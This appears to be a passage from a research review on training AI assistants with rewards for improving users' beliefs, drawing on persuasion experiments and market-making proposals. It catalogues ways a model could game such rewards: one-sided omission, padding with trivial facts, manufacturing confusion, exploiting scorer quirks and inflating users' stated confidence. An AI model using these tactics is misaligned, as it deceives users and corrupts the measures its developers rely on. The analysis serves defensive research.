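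Lying doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama to make up information, its false claims increased by 2.5 points but it was no more persuasive. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. A reward for changing minds can therefore produce false claims even if it doesn't favour them, because it gives the model no reason to avoid them.

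*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. On policy questions, AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite competitive debaters did. It also wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

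Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With so few groups, that comparison is weak evidence by itself, but other results are consistent with it. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

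Both studies measured opinions about policy without scoring them against an answer key. They show what can happen when a reward depends on how far a belief moves. Accuracy gain was designed to avoid that fault, but it has other weaknesses.

### Seven routes to a higher score

| Route | Scores it can raise | Evidence | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making users falsely confident | Fall in entropy, size of the belief change | Observed with people | Accuracy gain with an answer key |
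| Adding easy or useless facts | Any total over facts or claims | Observed with automatic fact-checking | Questions chosen before the answer |
| Confusing the user first | Any gain measured after the assistant has begun | Only argued | A starting belief measured beforehand |
| Spreading an answer over many turns | Size of the belief change, rewards per turn | Observed with simulated users | One score for the net change |
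| Teaching to the test | Any score with predictable questions | Observed with simulated students | Hidden, varied and delayed questions |
| Exploiting a simulated user's quirks | Any score from a simulated user | Observed with other automatic scorers | Several independent readers |
| Influencing what the user reports | Any score based on stated beliefs | Mostly argued | Tests and decisions |

**False confidence.** If the score is the fall in entropy, an assistant gains by making a user who is 70% sure of a falsehood 99% sure of it. A model can also mislead by leaving something out, as *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows with an example, adapted here to a company. Suppose a user thinks a company is 10% likely to go bankrupt this year. Learning that it has missed a loan payment would raise this to 40%, and learning also that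 the bank had agreed to the delay would bring it down to 20%. If the developer measures the size of the belief change, mentioning only the missed payment earns 0.45 bits and mentioning both facts earns 0.06, so the assistant scores higher by leaving out the bank's agreement.

Accuracy gain corrects this if the developer waits to see what happens to the company. Given the true 20% chance of bankruptcy, the half-story loses 0.07 bits on average and the full story gains 0.06. But if the developer trains on old cases and the model has information that this company failed, the half-story gains 2 bits and the full story only 1. Accuracy gain can therefore reward a one-sided argument for an answer the model already has. The argument brings the user closer to the truth about this company, but the model learns to argue one-sidedly, which will mislead users whenever its answer is wrong. Training on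 questions that nobody can answer yet, such as forecasts, removes this incentive, but the developer has to wait for the results.

**Easy and useless facts.** Many automatic checks split a text into claims and report the share that is true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that he is human. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could score over 80% without conveying substantial knowledge. Their remedy counts each fact once and weights it by how surprising it is. A claim that seemed 99% likely beforehand counts for about 0.01 bits, and one that seemed 12.5% likely counts for 3 bits. This removes the benefit of repetition, but a surprising fact can still be useless, like the name of the factory that made a user's antibiotic.

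Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a small Llama model with five published methods for making models more truthful. One method, FactGRPO, used a reward whose main term was

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

where $T$ is the number of claims and $S$ the number that evidence supports. Nine supported claims out of nine earn 0.90, and 19 out of 19 earn 0.95, whether or not the extra ten have anything to do with the request. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of this model's biographies, and its reward rose with their number. However, the other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher shares, up to 46%, so the training may not have caused the padding. A method called FAITH went the other way and taught the model to give one-word answers. Its biographies contained 0.4 supported claims on average and still had the highest share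 of supported claims. None of the five methods made the model substantially more factual than it had been before training.

Models trained with reward models also often pad mathematical solutions with correct but unnecessary steps, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). A model that chooses which claim it will be scored on can choose one it can't get wrong. In a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model trained with a logarithmic score for its stated confidence gave the useless answer "–1" with a confidence of zero, which is perfectly calibrated. The same paper found no such behaviour on HotpotQA, a more realistic set of questions. Band and colleagues' reward prevents this because the model doesn't choose the question.

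A model could raise its score by confusing the user and then clearing up the confusion. Suppose a user is 60% sure of the right answer. The assistant raises a spurious doubt, which lowers this to 20%, then resolves the doubt, which raises it to 95%. The accuracy gain over the whole conversation is 0.66 bits, but it looks like 2.25 bits if the developer takes the first measurement after the doubt or sets negative scores to zero. No experiment described here has caught a model doing this, but a model wouldn't have to plan it, because training would reinforce openings that happened to make the problem look harder.

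An assistant rewarded for gains in the user's accuracy earns nothing extra by splitting an explanation into ten messages, because the gains add up to the net change. But an assistant rewarded for the size of belief changes could earn more by moving the user's beliefs back and forth. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, rewards given at every turn also lengthened conversations with simulated users.

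Accuracy gain has a version of this problem because users forget. If a user goes from 50% to 90%, forgets the explanation within a month and asks again, the assistant earns the same 0.85 bits twice, whereas it would have earned them only once if the user had remembered the explanation.

**Teaching to the test.** The clearest observed case is AI tutors giving students the answers. A model can also teach the right material too narrowly. If the test on a medicine always covers only the dose, mentioning side effects won't raise the assistant's score.

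**Quirks of a simulated user.** A scoring model is usually less reliable on strange answers than on typical ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains why this matters when software picks the highest-scoring of many answers. If the scorer badly overrates something found in one answer in 100, a batch of 100 will include such an answer 63% of the time, and that answer will probably win. Reinforcement learning searches through far more answers. A developer can look for such quirks by adding sentences with no information to an answer and checking whether the score rises. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tested automatic checks of summaries this way, with additions such as a bare assertion that the source document supports the summary.

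**Influencing the report.** An assistant could end every explanation with "you can now be 99% sure of this", and some users would repeat the number when asked how sure they are. What people are willing to say can also change by a different amount than what they believe. In the experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), AI arguments for conspiracies raised private belief about as much, on average, as arguments against them lowered it. But the arguments against them had about three times as large an effect on what people were willing to post on social media.

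### What the defences cost

Measuring the user's belief before the conversation prevents the assistant from making it less accurate first. But the developer doesn't know what to ask until the user has sent a message, so the developer has to ask while the user is waiting for a reply. For a regular user, even this belief partly reflects what the assistant said in earlier conversations.

Hidden and varied questions need a large question bank, which the developer must keep out of the training text and continually replace. They also make the reward noisier. Suppose a topic has 20 points worth testing and each user answers questions on two of them, chosen at random. An explanation that covers ten of the points will cover both questions nearly a quarter of the time and neither just as often.

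Delayed tests prevent an assistant from earning much reward for beliefs that fade. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If responses are equally noisy both times, detecting the smaller effect takes about 46 times as many people. A delayed test also doesn't check whether a belief is true. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of its accurate claims from that of its false ones.

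Using several independent simulated readers makes it harder for a model to exploit the quirks of any one, but each reader requires more computation, and models trained on similar text may share the same quirks. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that look unlike the model's usual ones. This also penalizes unusually good explanations, because they look unusual too.

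Correctness checks would catch many of the false claims in the persuasion experiments. The checker that Amatya and colleagues used compares every claim with ten web search results. A typical biography from the untrained model had about 28 claims, so checking it required some 280 results. Two of the researchers also labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on it would penalise many true statements, probably obscure ones more than familiar ones. When the checker used each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for the same biographies. Checking individual claims also won't catch an assistant that mentions the missed loan payment but leaves out the bank's agreement.

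### Questions without an answer key

All these defences depend on somebody knowing the right answer, now or eventually. Nobody can look up whether a country should raise its minimum wage, whether eating meat is wrong, or which of several theories of consciousness is correct.

A developer could fill the gap with its own answer or with the model's. Suppose a user thinks it 30% likely that raising the minimum wage would be right, and a conversation raises this to 60%. The assistant gains 1 bit if the answer in the developer's key is yes, and loses 0.81 bits if it is no. The formula for accuracy gain is unchanged, but it now rewards the assistant for converting users to whatever answer the key contains. The reward model in the 2025 persuasion study did the same with its assigned positions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that companies that build persuasive AI could gain influence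 by choosing which positions their models argue for. A well-meaning developer would create the same problem if it mistook its opinion for the truth.

The simplest response is to limit the reward to questions with checkable answers. The assistant could earn a reward for teaching users what happened to employment after past rises in the minimum wage, but not for changing their views on the next one. Some scientific questions would become checkable as results came in. This limit keeps the developer's politics out of the reward formula, but they could still affect the choice of questions. An assistant rewarded for teaching ten facts that favour one side and two that favour the other would shift opinions without saying anything false. An assistant that learns to change beliefs on checkable questions might also become better at changing them on other questions. Between August 2024 and March 2025,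 OpenAI's general updates to GPT-4o made it 3.5 points more persuasive and lowered the share of its claims that were accurate by 12.5 points. OpenAI made those updates independently of the study that measured their effects.

Another reply is to score whether users understand the arguments. After a conversation about eating meat, the user might have to identify the argument that a thoughtful opponent of their view would make. The developer can determine the correct answer by asking such opponents. The reward would not depend on whether or how the user's own opinion changed. Somebody still has to choose which positions to include in the test, without leaving out serious views or making a fringe theory look like one side of an active scientific dispute. Many users also want help deciding between the arguments, not just understanding them.

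### Letting arguments compete

A more ambitious reply tries to work out what the user would think after hearing every relevant argument. It grew out of Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*, which suggests a way to get honest advice from an informant you don't trust. You pay the informant each time you change your mind. If they stopped while you were still wrong, they could earn another payment by showing you the rest of the evidence, so they have a reason to leave you with the right conclusion. Grace assumes that you can verify each piece of evidence but can't tell what the informant is holding back. She notes that you could save money by refusing to admit that you had changed your mind, so she suggests committing to act or bet on your stated belief.

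Evan Hubinger developed a similar idea for AI in 2020, in *AI safety via market making*. It uses two models, a predictor and an adversary, and a person. For a yes-or-no question such as whether a town should build a bypass, training could go like this:

1. The predictor estimates what the person will think at the end of the process. It starts at 50% in favour.
2. The adversary writes the argument that should move the person's view furthest from that estimate. It cites deaths on the main street, and the predictor moves to 80%.
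3. The adversary now gains most by pushing the other way. It points out that most of the deaths happened at a junction that the bypass wouldn't affect, and the predictor moves to 35%.
4. The exchange continues until new arguments stop moving the predictor, perhaps at 40%.
5. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final view. Training rewards the predictor for having been close to that view at every step.

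The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. A well-trained predictor should output 40% straight away, because it already accounts for the arguments the adversary would have made. The name comes from prediction markets, where a price stays stable only if no trader expects to profit by moving it. A developer could use the predictor's output in place of an answer key and reward an assistant for bringing users closer to what they would think on reflection.

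Hubinger's adversary has to optimize only for the effect of its current argument. Otherwise it could release information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each, a flaw that led the AI researcher Paul Christiano to give up on Grace's version. Hubinger also proposes letting the adversary question a saved copy of itself about an earlier argument, so that it can expose lies. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, argues that the method could replace a contest of persuasion with incentives that favour the truth.

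The main objection is that the process finds the view a person settles on, which may not be correct. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments might convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every reply. In the conspiracy experiments, AI was on average about as good at promoting false beliefs as at correcting them, which makes this worry realistic. But very large changes of mind were more common when AI argued against the conspiracy, so the paper suggests that truth might have the advantage when both sides have an AI.

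Readers of Hubinger's post also warned that an early argument might settle the estimate immediately by persuading the person to ignore everything that follows. Another problem is that the process might never settle. In one reader's example, the person must estimate how many of a very large number of coins landed heads but can look at only one coin at a time. An adversary that reveals a random coin each round always moves the estimate a little, but it would earn nothing if the predictor gave the right total at once. Hubinger replied that such an adversary wasn't short-sighted in the sense he meant, but agreed that nobody yet knew how to guarantee that kind of short-sightedness.

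Another reader asked what would happen if, for example, an educated person in 1690 were asked about the merits of liberal democracy. People have argued about that question for centuries without settling it, and a few rounds of training would capture only what that person happened to think when the rounds ended. On ethical questions, people with different values may also settle on different answers. That is acceptable if the aim is to predict each user's own considered view, but it doesn't give the developer one set of correct answers for everybody.

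Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend the method beyond yes-or-no questions. Copies of a model add information one after another until none of them can gain by adding more. The reward for message $n$ is then

$$R_n = E\big[\,U(a_n) - U(a_{n-1}) \mid \text{all messages}\,\big] - c_n$$

where $a_n$ is what the person would have chosen after message $n$, $U$ is how well that choice turns out and $c_n$ is the cost of the message. The person judges every message at the end, with all the others in view. In the bankruptcy example, the assistant that mentioned only the missed payment would lose its reward as soon as another copy brought up the bank.

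The two researchers also describe a case where this fails. A misleading rebuttal to a true message can be easy to make but very hard to answer. For example, someone might correctly say that a vaccine is safe, and someone else might reply with a misleading graph that would take a course in statistics to explain. The model would probably lose that exchange, so it scores better by not mentioning that the vaccine is safe. The method therefore favours claims that are easy to defend, which is a drawback on the technical questions where people most need help.

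### The same risks under approval

Approval isn't automatically a safer reward. When the 2026 study limited AI to short, slow messages, people rated their learning about 12 points lower out of 100 and their enjoyment 6 points lower. Training on those ratings would favour long messages packed with claims, just as training on persuasion would. Users couldn't tell which claims were false, so their approval wouldn't have penalised the false ones. Rewarding accuracy gain would penalise a false claim whenever it left users further from the truth on a question the developer tested. Approval training has also taught models to manipulate the few users who reward manipulation.

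Developers can check accuracy gain against results on new questions and later tests, which is its advantage over approval. If the score rises and those results don't, something has gone wrong. Approval can't be checked this way unless the developer also measures learning. The fourth premise therefore looks defensible for questions with a reliable answer key, provided that the developer hides the questions, measures the user's starting belief early and keeps testing on people. The evidence is still limited, because no experiment described here has trained an assistant heavily on accuracy gain with real users.

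Without an answer key, rewarding a model for changing users' minds is worse than rewarding it for their approval. Approval training tends to make a model agree with what each user already thinks, so its errors vary from user to user. A reward for converting users pushes them all toward the same position, including those who object. In the 2026 study, 48% of people who at first opposed the position they discussed supported it after talking to AI.
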